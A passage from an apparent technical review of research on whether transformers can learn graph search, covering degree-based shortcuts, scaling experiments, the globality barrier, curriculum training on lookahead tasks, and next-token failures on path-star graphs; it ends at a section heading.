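With a limit of 4, the network fell back on the global part for the graphs it could not solve. With a limit of 2, it learned the distances it had seen but failed on pairs three edges apart. Ye and colleagues attribute this failure to the general difficulty transformers have with problems longer than those in training. Their own analysis of the forces in training suggests that the difficulty arises here because the training data had no pairs three edges apart, so the loss did not require the network to score them correctly. The training data therefore needs to include the hardest graphs the network can solve and exclude harder ones.

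Applying this rule requires knowledge that is rarely available. In these experiments, the number of layers determines the model's capacity, and a program can compute each graph's diameter. For ordinary text, nobody knows a model's corresponding limit or how to measure whether a passage exceeds it.

### Removing the clue from the data

Another approach is to leave the distances alone and build graphs in which vertex degrees give no clue to the answer. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) does this in a reachability benchmark. Its generator draws a random tree of 20 vertices and adds a disconnected copy with different labels. The question gives a start vertex in the original tree and two candidates: a vertex reachable from the start and the matching vertex in the copy. The reachable candidate is 3 to 16 edges from the start, with an average of 8.3.

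The two candidates have the same depth and the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, so a rule that scores them by degree gives both the same score and is right half the time. Tests that use two equal chains or two equal cliques also rely on pairs of copies. The benchmark extends this idea to irregular graphs and uses it for training as well as testing.

The design blocks rules that use only the candidates, but it cannot make distant connections learnable. According to Ye and colleagues, a network learns to use node degrees because some connections lie outside its range. If those connections remain in the data and degrees no longer help, the network may have to guess or find some other regularity. This fits Frydenlund's suspicion that shortcuts are a symptom of a deeper difficulty.

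Transformers can learn simple rules first even when every graph in the task is connected. In the star experiments of Xu and colleagues, small transformers usually began by naming any neighbour of the start, which requires only finding the edges that leave it. Learning this took longer with more branches, and with ten branches the networks did not learn it at all. Some of the networks trained with fewer branches then abruptly learned to choose the right branch.

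In the remaining runs, the networks memorised individual examples, so the loss on the training graphs kept falling while the loss on new graphs began to rise. The networks that Ye and colleagues trained on a billion graphs, each seen once, could not have lowered their loss much by memorising. They needed a rule that worked on new graphs from the same distribution, and counting degrees was one such rule.

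### When hard examples help

The remedy is consistent with the results of Saparov and colleagues if difficulty is measured against the network's range. Their six-layer network learned to search because the balanced distribution contained many more hard problems than the naive one, but even the hardest balanced problems, with a lookahead of 20, were within the range of six layers of path merging.

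The naive distribution resembles the experiment with diameters limited to 2, because the training data in both created little need for a longer search. Similarly, the network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads limited to 12 had enough layers to search further, but it hardly generalised beyond that limit.

The comparison is limited because the theory covers predicting the connectivity matrix of undirected graphs, while Saparov and colleagues trained models to predict the next vertex in directed graphs. Their goal was always reachable, so no disconnected graphs penalised the model for wrongly predicting a connection. False branches may have penalised shortcuts in a similar way, since a rule that favours every neighbour of the start equally cannot choose between them. A direct test would train networks of different depths on the same balanced graphs and check whether shortcuts return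 when the lookahead exceeds what a network's depth can cover.

The order of the examples can matter even for a network with enough range. Huang and colleagues trained the same language model in two ways on lookaheads up to 256. It stalled at about 45 per cent accuracy when trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, but reached 98 per cent when the difficulty rose in stages. The architecture could evidently represent a solution even for the hardest examples, but they were too hard to learn from at the beginning. A fixed limit such as 3ᴸ does not account for this effect of training order.

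## Larger graphs and larger models trained from scratch

Saparov and colleagues showed that a six-layer transformer trained on their balanced distribution can learn to search graphs of up to 41 vertices. They then ran two experiments, one on larger graphs and one on larger networks. In both, they trained the networks from random weights on balanced graphs and measured the loss on new graphs from the naive generator.

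### Larger graphs

The first experiment varied the maximum graph size from 9 to 49 vertices in steps of two. For each size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks that differed only in their random seed, for a total of 294 runs. A run counted as converged if its training accuracy had reached 99.5 per cent after 236 million examples.

As the graphs grew, the share of runs that converged fell towards zero. The lowest test loss among the converged runs rose, and it rose faster at larger sizes, so even the best networks learned the task less well.

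The 99.5 per cent cut-off is strict, however. The six-layer network that searched 41-vertex graphs was right on about 99.0 per cent of test problems, averaged over lookaheads from 1 to 20. Every example was new to it, so its training accuracy was probably similar, and it would have missed the cut-off. It had also trained on 883 million examples, nearly four times as many as these runs. A run that missed the cut-off after 236 million examples may have been close to it or just learning slowly.

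### Larger networks

For the second experiment, the researchers fixed the graph size at 31 vertices and trained networks with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, using four seeds for each size. These counts exclude the parameters that turn tokens into vectors. The loss first fell to a plateau near 1 and later, once a network had solved the task, to a much lower level. Larger networks reached the plateau after fewer examples, but a network's size was not discernibly related to how much training it needed to solve the task.

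Guessing evenly gives a loss of 0.69 between two answers and 1.10 among three. The plateau, at a loss near 1, would therefore fit a network that outputs some neighbour of the start, but not reliably the one that leads to the goal. The small transformers that Xu and colleagues trained on star graphs went through the same stage. If this reading is right, extra parameters sped up learning of the part of the task that requires no search and had no measurable effect on the rest.

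### What "hidden size 16" means

The paper gives the networks in the first experiment a "hidden size" of 16. This term normally means the number of entries in each vector, but the vectors here must be longer. Each one joins a one-hot code for the token to another for its position, and a one-hot code has one entry for every possible value, with all but one set to zero. The six-layer network has the same stated hidden size, but its 128 positions and 41 vertex numbers alone require 169 entries. It also had about a million parameters, whereas with 16-entry vectors it would have had about 9,000.

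The parameter counts from the second experiment allow a closer reconstruction of the models. Let d be the number of entries in a vector. Each layer has four d × d matrices for attention and two for the feed-forward network, whose width is also d, so eight layers have about 48d² parameters. If the inputs follow the pattern of the 128-token inputs, with three tokens per edge plus five more, an input for 31 vertices and 31 edges has 98 positions.

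| Published parameters | Vector length that fits | Entries left after 98 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 134 | 36 |
| 1.3 million | 162 | 64 |
| 6.0 million | 354 | 256 |
| 60.4 million | 1,122 | 1,024 |

Three of the remainders are powers of two, as is usual for such a setting, and 36 is enough for 31 vertex numbers and five other symbols. The "hidden size" therefore seems to set the length of the token part of the vector, which must be long enough for the one-hot code. A setting of 16 is below that minimum for all but the smallest graphs, so it has no effect on the others.

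On this reading, the networks in the first experiment grew with the graphs, from about 0.1 million parameters for 9 vertices to about 2 million for 49, and only the number of layers stayed the same. The paper's appendix supports this. In a repeat of the experiment, the researchers matched the vector length to the original "for the same maximum input graph size", which would be unnecessary if the original had used only one length. If so, convergence became rarer on larger graphs even though the networks were also wider.

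### Masked networks and English sentences

The repeat used networks closer to today's language models, with a causal mask, learned token vectors instead of one-hot codes, and rotary positional embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. The results were similar. Learning became harder as graphs grew from 9 to 49 vertices, and on 31-vertex graphs it became no easier as networks grew from 2.2 to 60.4 million parameters. These results are weaker evidence than the originals because each setting had only two seeds, but they make it less likely that the unusual input format caused the difficulty.

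Saparov and colleagues also replaced the edge list with English sentences such as "if Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". They trained models with maximum graph sizes of 6, 9, 14, 19, 25 and 30 vertices, using five seeds for each. Training again became harder as the graphs grew, and the difficulty rose more steeply when measured by computation than by number of examples. Longer inputs would account for part of that, because an edge takes twelve tokens in this format (counting punctuation) instead of three.

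The sentences all follow one template, so the experiment tests whether the difficulty persists in a wordier notation. It does not test whether knowledge of English helps, because these networks also started from random weights and were trained on no other text.

### Does this show that scale will not help?

Saparov and colleagues infer from these experiments that "increasing model scale will not lead to robust search abilities". Two usual explanations for failure, too little data and too few layers, are indeed unlikely. A generator supplied new examples throughout training. The largest possible lookahead is 15 in a graph of 31 vertices and 24 in one of 49, and the construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* handles a lookahead of 33 with eight layers. That construction uses a simplified form of attention, but the ordinary six-layer network had already handled lookaheads of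 20.

The evidence about parameter count is much weaker. The largest network had 60.4 million parameters, and Huang and colleagues have since trained models 46 times that size on a similar task. The experiment also enlarged the networks only by lengthening their vectors, and the main networks kept a single attention head per layer. More heads might have let each position extend several partial paths at once.

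Saparov and colleagues trained every network with the Sophia optimizer at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the best value often depends on network size. Huang and colleagues tuned it separately for each model size, and again for networks with random weights, which made little progress at the low rates that suit pretrained models. Because Saparov and colleagues did not tune it, a poor setting may have hidden an advantage of the larger networks.

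Four seeds are also too few to reveal a moderate benefit. Suppose a larger network doubled the chance of success from one in four to one in two. With four runs of each, the larger network would still have no more successes than the smaller one about a third of the time. The researchers report large differences between seeds.

The choice of 31 vertices further limits the conclusion. Networks of different sizes could solve the task on graphs of this size, so the experiment compared how quickly they solved it. Testing whether larger networks can solve graphs that smaller ones can't would require training them on graphs where small networks almost always fail.

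Saparov and colleagues are more cautious in their closing discussion than in their summary. They allow that much larger models might learn to search, and that other training procedures or architectures might help. Later work supports that caution, since Huang and colleagues found that larger models reach greater lookaheads when the difficulty rises in stages. The 2024 experiments establish only that, with this training procedure, making an eight-layer network wider did not noticeably help it learn to search sooner on 31-vertex graphs.

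### One long cycle or two short ones

If the networks had enough data and enough layers, the difficulty must lie in how training finds a solution. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give the main theoretical account of this difficulty, which they call the globality barrier, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They illustrate it with the cycle task, a directed version of the problem of telling one ring from two, on which the conditional bounds on depth are based.

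Each problem is a directed graph with 2n vertices, and the network must determine whether two given vertices are connected. Half of the time, the edges form one cycle through all the vertices, and the two given vertices are n steps apart. Otherwise, the edges form two separate cycles of n vertices, with one of the given vertices in each. For n = 7, the network must distinguish one cycle of 14 vertices from two cycles of 7.

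As with the undirected rings, neither counting edges nor looking at a small part of the graph helps. Any six edges of the 14-vertex graph form open chains, and every arrangement of such chains is equally likely in both cases. Completing a small cycle or linking the two vertices in the question takes at least seven edges.

The globality degree makes this precise. Let X be the input tokens, Y the answer and P the histogram of the input, which records how often each token occurs. The globality degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k token positions satisfies

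I(X[S], P; Y) = n^(−O(1)).

Here n is the length of the input, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side means that the information may shrink as the input grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n. The globality degree is therefore the number of tokens one must look at together to get any useful hint about the answer. For the cycle task, it is at least the length of the smaller cycle.

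Random graphs usually have a much lower globality degree, because vertex degrees give hints. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on directed graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges. In half of the questions, a path of one to four edges led from the first vertex to the second. The transformer reached about 80 per cent accuracy. A rule that answers "not connected" only when no edge leaves the first vertex or none enters the second would have scored about 82 per cent, and this condition held almost every time the network answered "not connected". On graphs made of cycles, where the rule is useless, the network always answered "connected" and was right half the time, even when the cycles had only two or four vertices. A low globality degree makes a task easier to learn, but the network may learn a shortcut.

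### Why training gets no signal

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn a task, at least weakly, if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input size n grows. Weak learning means that the model's accuracy beats guessing by at least some fixed power of 1/n. The conjecture covers networks of any polynomial size, so if it is true, increasing the number of parameters polynomially with n would not be enough to efficiently learn tasks whose globality degree grows.

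They proved the negative half for a variant with three strands. The graph has n levels of three vertices each. Three edges lead from each level to the next, and three lead from the last level back to the first. Each set of three edges can send the strands straight on or permute them. After a full round, the strands either return to where they began, forming three cycles of length n, or join into one cycle of length 3n, which happens with probability 2/3.

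If any one of the n sets of edges is hidden, the rest give no information about the answer. Three arrangements of the hidden set are consistent with the problem, all equally likely. One produces three cycles and the other two produce one long cycle, so the odds are still 1 to 2.

The proof constructs a large family of tasks by exchanging the contents of two sets of edges. Such an exchange leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged but can change the answer, because the order of permutations matters. The tasks look the same to an untrained network, but the answers to two randomly chosen tasks are almost uncorrelated. No single function can therefore correlate noticeably with the answers to more than a few tasks. The gradient depends on how the correct answers correlate with small changes in the network's output, so for a typical task in the family, it contains almost no information about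 how to update the network.

The theorem assumes weights and position codes drawn from a normal distribution, attention without a causal mask, gradients averaged over the whole distribution or very large batches, and updates of limited precision. Abbe and colleagues expect that a causal mask or well-chosen position codes could make some tasks of higher globality learnable. The general conjecture remains unproved, and neither it nor the theorem covers networks that start from pretrained weights.

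In experiments on the original cycle task, the number of training steps needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The networks were similar to GPT-2, had 10, 25 or 85 million parameters, and trained on 512 new examples per step. After 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples, the smallest network had still not learned the task for n = 7, where the graphs have only 14 vertices.

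### What the barrier predicts for larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained a network with about a tenth as many parameters to search 41-vertex graphs. The mix of training problems probably explains much of the difference. Every cycle problem of a given size is equally hard, while the balanced distribution includes every lookahead from 1 up. When Abbe and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of cycle problems with n from 2 to 7, the network learned the sizes in order of difficulty, and its accuracy on n = 7 began to rise within 30,000 steps. Adding easy examples lowers the distribution's globality degree, because a few tokens are enough to answer some of the problems.

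The next-vertex task is even easier to solve in part. A single edge leaving the start narrows the answer to one of a few neighbours, so a network can beat random guessing without any search, which matches the plateau near a loss of 1. Choosing between two equally long branches is harder, because a few edges do not connect either neighbour to a distant goal. In balanced graphs, however, a network can first learn this choice at a lookahead of 2, then at 3, and so on.

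The barrier predicts that long searches are very hard to learn without shorter ones, so it does not imply that training on balanced graphs, which include both, must fail at some size. As graphs grow from 31 to 49 vertices, the longest lookahead rises from 15 to 24, and the share of examples at each lookahead falls from one in 15 to one in 24. A network then has more stages to learn and less training at each, which could explain why fewer runs converge. But the theory does not predict how fast this decline should be, because it covers only the first improvement over guessing. Abbe and colleagues leave the later stages to future work.

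In a related task, a model must answer questions that require k steps of lookup in a single forward pass. Yao and colleagues found in 2025 that the amount of data small networks needed to learn this task from scratch grew exponentially with k. Huang and colleagues cite this result and say that a curriculum reduces the data requirement but does not remove it. In their own experiments, the starting weights mattered a great deal. A pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters learned lookaheads of up to 128 even when all difficulties were mixed from the beginning, while the largest graphs in the from-scratch experiments had room for only 24 steps.

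## Training on easier problems first

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues, including Saparov, published more hopeful findings than the group's original scaling result. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on next-vertex problems, increasing the lookahead in stages. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, learned lookaheads of up to 256 this way. Within one model family, larger models reached larger lookaheads than smaller ones.

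### How the stages work

The problems come from a modified version of DeepRD, the generator that Rameshkumar and colleagues built to test reasoning models. It turns each graph into English rules with invented attributes. In one example, Krystal is "ugphi". One chain of rules leads from "ugphi" to "nwazao" and then to the goal, "asico". Another leads from "ugphi" to "itaema" and then to "isum". The model has to complete the sentence "Krystal is" with "nwazao", without writing any steps first.

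The deepest problems at every stage have this shape, with two equally long chains leaving the start. At a lookahead of 256, the model has to read 512 shuffled rules. Training proceeds as follows:

1. In stage k, set the maximum lookahead to L = k × s, where s is the step size.
2. Draw the lookahead of each problem uniformly from 1 to L. Easier problems therefore stay in the mix, which helps to prevent the model from forgetting them.
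3. Name the attributes from a pool of 2(L + 1) invented words, one more than the deepest problem needs.
4. Train for at least 200 updates, and move to the next stage once the model has answered 98 per cent of the latest 800 problems correctly.

The achieved lookahead is the maximum lookahead in the last stage the model completed. It can slightly overstate what the model has learned, because the 98 per cent accuracy needed to pass a stage is an average over all lookaheads. At L = 244, a model could guess between the two branches at the nine deepest lookaheads and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

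Growing the pool of words during training also helps. Within 100,000 petaFLOPs of training (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), Qwen3-0.6B completed a lookahead of 128 with the growing pool, but only 96 when the pool was full-sized from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that with many words, each one appears in too few contexts and the model tends to memorise.

Other runs used pools that grew faster, which let the deepest problems have three or four branches. The achieved lookahead fell to 72 and 64. The extra branches probably did more harm than the extra words, since the run with the full pool had even more words and still reached 96.

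### The same compute with and without stages

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without stages, drawing lookaheads from the full range up to the target throughout training. The table gives the compute, in thousands of petaFLOPs, that each method needed to reach 98 per cent accuracy on new problems. The staged runs used a step size of 8.

| Target lookahead | With stages | Without stages | Speedup |
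|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 66.5 | 82.8 | 1.25 |
| 104 | 66.5 | 106 | 1.59 |
| 112 | 74.3 | 140 | 1.89 |
| 120 | 74.3 | 106 | 1.42 |
| 128 | 81.8 | 186 | 2.27 |
| 256 | 259 | Not reached | – |

For targets up to 128, training in stages reduces compute but is not essential. The exact speedups are unreliable because each comes from a single random seed. For example, direct training needed less compute for a target of 120 than for the easier target of 112.

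At 256 the difference is one of kind. Direct training levelled off at about 45 per cent. That is no better than guessing between two branches, so this model may have learned to find the edges leaving the start and little more. (Some of the easier problems may have more branches, which would lower the rate for guessing.)

The direct runs also included easy problems, but with a target of 256, only 3 per cent of the problems had a lookahead of 8 or less, whereas all of them did in the first stage of the curriculum. Easy problems are also shorter, so the model can train on more of them with the same compute.

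Intermediate step sizes worked best. Within 300,000 petaFLOPs, training with a step of 8 or 16 reached the target lookahead of 256, while a step of 4 reached 212 and a step of 1 only 145. Training stalled at a lookahead of 192 with a step of 32, and at 128 with a step of 64. Huang and colleagues point out that larger steps make training more like direct training, which uses a single step of 256.

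The stall in the last of these runs is still odd, because the model could already solve two thirds of the problems in the stage where it got stuck. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) traces similar plateaus in reinforcement learning to gaps between difficulty levels, but the stages here include every lookahead up to the maximum, so they have no such gaps.

### Why stages can avoid an exponential cost

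In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao and colleagues measured how much training without stages can hinder learning on a related task. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in one forward pass. The prompt does not contain the facts, so the model has to retrieve and combine what it learned from separate sentences about 500 people and 20 relations.

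About 20,000 training questions were enough for the models to learn two-step questions, but three steps took ten times as many and four steps a hundred times as many. The increase came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations, which multiplies by 20 with every step, rather than from the number of lookups. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the models learned four-step questions from the original 20,000.

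When training began with two-step questions and added longer ones in stages, models needed only twice the original number of questions to learn three steps and five times that number to learn four. Mixing in the shorter questions from the start helped much less, and learning four steps still took a hundred times the original number. According to Yao and colleagues, the models trained in stages first built the early lookups in their lower layers and then added later lookups above them, whereas the others had to form the whole sequence at once.

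Their models performed the lookups one after another in successive layers. The paper also proves that k steps require at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. This bound is very weak. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only when k exceeds that number. The evidence for one lookup per layer comes from the experiments.

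Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove that stages can remove an exponential cost. Their task follows one of N items through a series of permutations, or shuffles. The input gives k of these, σ₁ to σₖ. Another k, π₁ to πₖ, are hidden, and the network has to learn them from examples. The answer is the item's final position:

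f(σ, x) = (σₖ ∘ πₖ ∘ … ∘ σ₁ ∘ π₁)(x).

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute this. The lower bound applies to methods that learn only from full-length examples and use averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does. For such a method, either the number of averages or the number of examples must be at least N raised to a power proportional to k. The visible shuffles scatter the items after every hidden shuffle, so a network that has learned only some of the hidden shuffles gives answers that hardly correlate with the right ones, and it gets almost no reward for its partial progress.

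Short examples give the network a useful training signal. In the first stage, each series contains one hidden and one visible shuffle, and the first layer learns the hidden shuffles. Each later stage doubles the length of the series, and the next layer learns to join two results from the layer below. With this schedule, roughly k⁴N⁶ examples are enough, so the number grows only polynomially. Each layer doubles the network's range, as in path merging.

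The proof does not carry over directly to graph search, where the input contains the whole graph. The globality barrier of Abbe and colleagues is closer to that case. The proof also differs from the experiments in two ways. First, it allows the length to double at each stage, whereas Qwen3-0.6B stalled when the length increased from 128 to 192. Second, it shows that training on all the lengths at once also works, because the upper layers receive no useful signal until the lower ones have learned their part, so learning happens in the right order without separate stages.

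Different proportions may explain why the two papers' results on mixing differ. For a length of 256, Wang and colleagues mix only the lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, with equal weight, so each of the nine lengths makes up a ninth of the training signal. When Huang and colleagues trained directly, each lookahead made up only 1/256 of the examples. Training directly on a mixture weighted towards short searches would test this explanation.

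A curriculum can also remove written steps in stages. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the parity of k unknown bits among n. Gradient methods cannot learn this task from polynomially many examples that show only the answers. A simplified transformer does learn it from polynomially many examples if the training text first shows all the intermediate results and then drops them over log₂ k stages. After training, it gives the answer in one forward pass.

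When Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied this method to simple state machines in *Learning through Internalization*, accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as the model absorbed more of the steps. A curriculum can evidently lead a network to either a shortcut or a general method.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, state that in reinforcement learning, training in stages helps only if all the stages together take less training than learning the final task directly. Direct training may already be efficient when models write out their reasoning. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering problems by difficulty in that setting. On arithmetic problems of at least 11 steps, for example, Qwen3-0.6B scored 28 per cent after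 training in random order and 30 per cent after training from easy to hard.

### Larger models and their apparent ceilings

To test the effect of model size, Huang and colleagues trained four sizes of Pythia, a family of models pretrained on the same text. They used a step of 1 and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each size. After one million petaFLOPs of training, the models with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters had reached lookaheads of 9, 44, 58 and 94.

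The larger models also needed fewer examples. The 410-million-parameter model took 55 billion tokens to complete a lookahead of 32, the 1.4-billion model took 8.7 billion and the 2.8-billion model took 6.2 billion. The two smaller models both have 24 layers, so depth cannot explain the gap between them. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, wider networks had no visible advantage.

The smallest model got no further than a lookahead of 9 after about a trillion tokens, which the researchers attributed to insufficient capacity. But Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network, with about a million parameters, had learned lookaheads of 20 from edge lists, so parameter count alone cannot explain the failure. The wordier input or the training procedure may have contributed.

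All the models slowed down as they advanced. Some slowing is inevitable because deeper problems are longer. If every stage took the same number of updates, compute per stage would grow in proportion to the lookahead L, and total compute in proportion to L². Lookahead would then grow without limit, as the square root of total compute. The question is whether progress slows more than this.

Huang and colleagues compared two curves for the achieved lookahead L after compute C:

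power law: L = aCᵖ

saturating exponential: L = L_max (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^q))

The power law never stops rising, while the saturating exponential approaches a ceiling, L_max. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the fitted values are L_max = 82, C₀ = 500,000 petaFLOPs and q = 0.371. The researchers also fitted both curves to the first 70 per cent of the completed stages and used them to predict the rest. The last two columns show the typical errors of those predictions, in steps of lookahead.

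| Model | Deepest completed stage | Fitted ceiling (95% interval) | Error, power law | Error, saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 51 (49–57) | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 (78–83) | 16.1 | 0.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 (175–315) | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 (304–404) | 23.9 | 17.1 |

The evidence for a ceiling is good for the two smaller Pythia models, which had come within about 10 per cent of theirs. The last five stages used 42 per cent of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's compute. For Qwen3-0.6B, even the better curve was off by 17 steps on the later stages, which is a reason to distrust the value of 324.

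The 2.8-billion-parameter model had covered only 57 per cent of the distance to its supposed ceiling. Successive errors in one training run are not independent, so Huang and colleagues made a stricter comparison based on the number of updates each stage took. The saturating curve predicted these numbers better for the three smaller models, although for the 1.4-billion-parameter model the result depended on where they split the data. For the largest model, the two curves predicted equally well and the fit gave no ceiling, so the figure of 235 should not count as a measured limit.

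A fitted ceiling also depends on the assumed formula. The researchers also tried a power law that can approach a maximum, but the best fit made it effectively a logarithm, which rises forever. It fitted less well than the saturating exponential, but an unbounded curve is still possible beyond the data. More training would help to decide between the two. At 20 million petaFLOPs, four times the compute already used on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the saturating curve for that model gives a lookahead of 80 and the power law gives 113.

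A ceiling also depends on the training schedule, as well as the model. With a step of 1, Qwen3-0.6B needed 1.49 million petaFLOPs to reach 244, but with a step of 8 it reached 256 using 259,000 petaFLOPs. The fitted curve describes the slower schedule, and a better schedule might have a different limit. The completed stages already show that larger Pythia models get further, regardless of these fits.

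### Pretrained and random starting weights

The same curriculum works far less well on a model that starts from random weights, even with a learning rate chosen for that case. After 1.5 million petaFLOPs, Pythia-1.4B had reached a lookahead of 63 from pretrained weights and 23 from random ones. Qwen3-0.6B had reached 244 and 35, respectively. The pretrained Pythia model had passed 23 with about 53 times less compute, and the pretrained Qwen3 model had passed 35 with about 117 times less.

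These ratios leave out the compute used for pretraining, but the pretrained model keeps its advantage when that compute is counted. Huang and colleagues also started from a copy of Pythia-1.4B saved after 210 billion tokens of pretraining. By their own rule of six operations per parameter and token, that pretraining used about 1.8 million petaFLOPs. Training on graph search used another 500,000 and brought the model to a lookahead of 57. When trained from random weights, the same model had not reached a lookahead of 32 after the same total of 2.3 million petaFLOPs. Pretraining on ordinary text therefore improved graph search more than using the same compute for extra graph search training.

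Even 2.1 billion tokens of pretraining cut the compute needed for a lookahead of 8 to about an eighth. The researchers suggest that the curriculum builds on abilities the pretrained model already has. One may be finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what follows it, which is needed to join two rules. In another run, Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 128 with about the usual compute, even though its original weights were frozen and only small added matrices were trained. This fits the idea that the pretrained model already had much of what it needed.

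Starting from random weights may also lower the limit. The fitted ceiling for Qwen3-0.6B fell from 324 to 120 with random weights, but that run had completed only 61, so 120 is another long extrapolation.

### Transfer to other reasoning tests

To test whether the skill carries over, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in stages up to a lookahead of 48, with 6 per cent ordinary instruction data in the mix. They compared it on 14 reasoning benchmarks with a copy trained directly at 48 using the same compute. Neither model wrote out its reasoning. On 13 of the benchmarks, the score depended on which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability.

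The staged model did better on 11 of the 14 tests, and on eight of them the difference was statistically significant. The largest gain was on a version of ProofWriter, which tests deductions from stated rules, where accuracy rose from 40.6 to 54.9 per cent. But the significance tests account only for variation due to the choice of test questions. Each model was trained with a single seed, so a second run might give a different pattern. The staged model's score on this version of ProofWriter also fluctuated during training. It was 41, 34, 39 and 55 per cent at four successive points.

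Two other comparisons make the gain look smaller. The original Qwen3-1.7B, with no further training, beat the staged model on four benchmarks, and a copy trained only on instruction data beat the staged model on six. Averaged over all 14 benchmarks, the staged model scored 53.0 per cent, the instruction-only model 51.8, the directly trained model 49.1 and the original 47.7. Most of the staged model's lead over the directly trained model may therefore be due to direct training on synthetic proofs helping less than ordinary instruction data. On NLGraph, the benchmark closest to graph search, the staged model scored 43.7 per cent and the directly trained model 46.2, a difference within sampling error.

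### What this changes in the 2024 conclusion

Saparov and colleagues had inferred that larger models would not acquire robust search. As a general prediction about transformers, that no longer holds, since larger Pythia models learned deeper searches in a single forward pass. The original measurements still stand, because the two sets of experiments differ in almost everything:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
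|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 60.4 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
| Starting weights in the size comparison | Random | Pretrained |
| Input in the size comparison | Edge lists | English sentences with invented words |
| Graphs | Balanced, with some merging paths | Two separate chains in the deepest problems |
| Order of training | All lookaheads from the start | Rising in stages |
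| Learning rate | The same for every size | Tuned for each size |

It is unclear why scale helps now, because Huang and colleagues compared sizes only in pretrained models trained with the curriculum. Larger models may have gained more from pretraining. The two runs from random weights cannot settle this, because the smaller model went further than the larger one and the two have different architectures. Training several sizes from random weights, with and without the curriculum, would separate its effect from that of pretraining.

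Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so even a search from both ends that advanced one edge per layer would cover only 56 steps. To handle 256, the model presumably joins longer stretches of path. But the shape of the graphs also limits the result. Two separate chains form a star, so a model can find the path by tracing the only incoming edges back from the goal. Huang and colleagues did not test their models on balanced graphs, where that rule fails because paths merge.

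## Next-token training on star-shaped graphs

The hardest problems that Qwen3-0.6B learned in the curriculum experiments are path-star graphs. Two years earlier, language models had failed on much smaller graphs of the same shape. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models to write the path to the goal, but the models chose the arm at random even when the graph had only two arms of five vertices. Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed next-token prediction, the standard objective for training language models. Later work reproduced the failure, but ordinary language models have since learned the task.

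### Only one token requires a search

In the smallest of these graphs, the start S has two arms, S → A → B → C → G and S → P → Q → R → T. The input lists the eight edges in random order, followed by the start S and the goal G. The network has to write the whole path, S A B C G, whereas in Saparov and colleagues' star distribution it predicts only the first step, A.

Language models normally train with teacher forcing. At each position, the network predicts the next token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else itself. If r₁, r₂, … are the vertices of the path, the loss is

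−Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | graph, question, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

For the example, this gives five predictions:

| Token to predict | Correct tokens before it | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| S | – | Copy the start from the question |
| A | S | Find out whether A or P leads to G |
| B | S A | Look up the edge that leaves A |
| C | S A B | Look up the edge that leaves B |
| G | S A B C | Look up the edge that leaves C, or copy the goal |

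Only predicting A requires a search. A network that copies, looks up edges and guesses between A and P has a loss of ln 2 per problem, all of it from predicting A. When this network generates a path on its own, it is right half the time. If it begins with P, it continues to Q, R and T.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. They argue that the model learns the lookup quickly, after which B, C and G contribute nothing more to the loss. Those tokens could otherwise have helped to teach the real solution, which is to trace the path back from G, following the only edge into each node. More data does not help, because the lookup fits any number of examples.

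Training then has to find that solution from A alone. The network must step back from G to C, from C to B and from B to A. If there are ten candidate rules for each step, there are 1,000 combinations, and a wrong rule at any step leads to an arbitrary vertex. Partial progress therefore does not reduce the loss, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, however, that a network inclined to use the same rule at every step has only ten possibilities to try.

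This argument differs from the more familiar objection that small errors accumulate as a language model writes. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 200-token text has about an 87 per cent chance of containing an error. On path-star graphs, the error comes at the first choice. When the researchers gave a small transformer the correct first vertex, it wrote the rest of the path almost perfectly, even on arms of 40 vertices.

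### The failure in 2024

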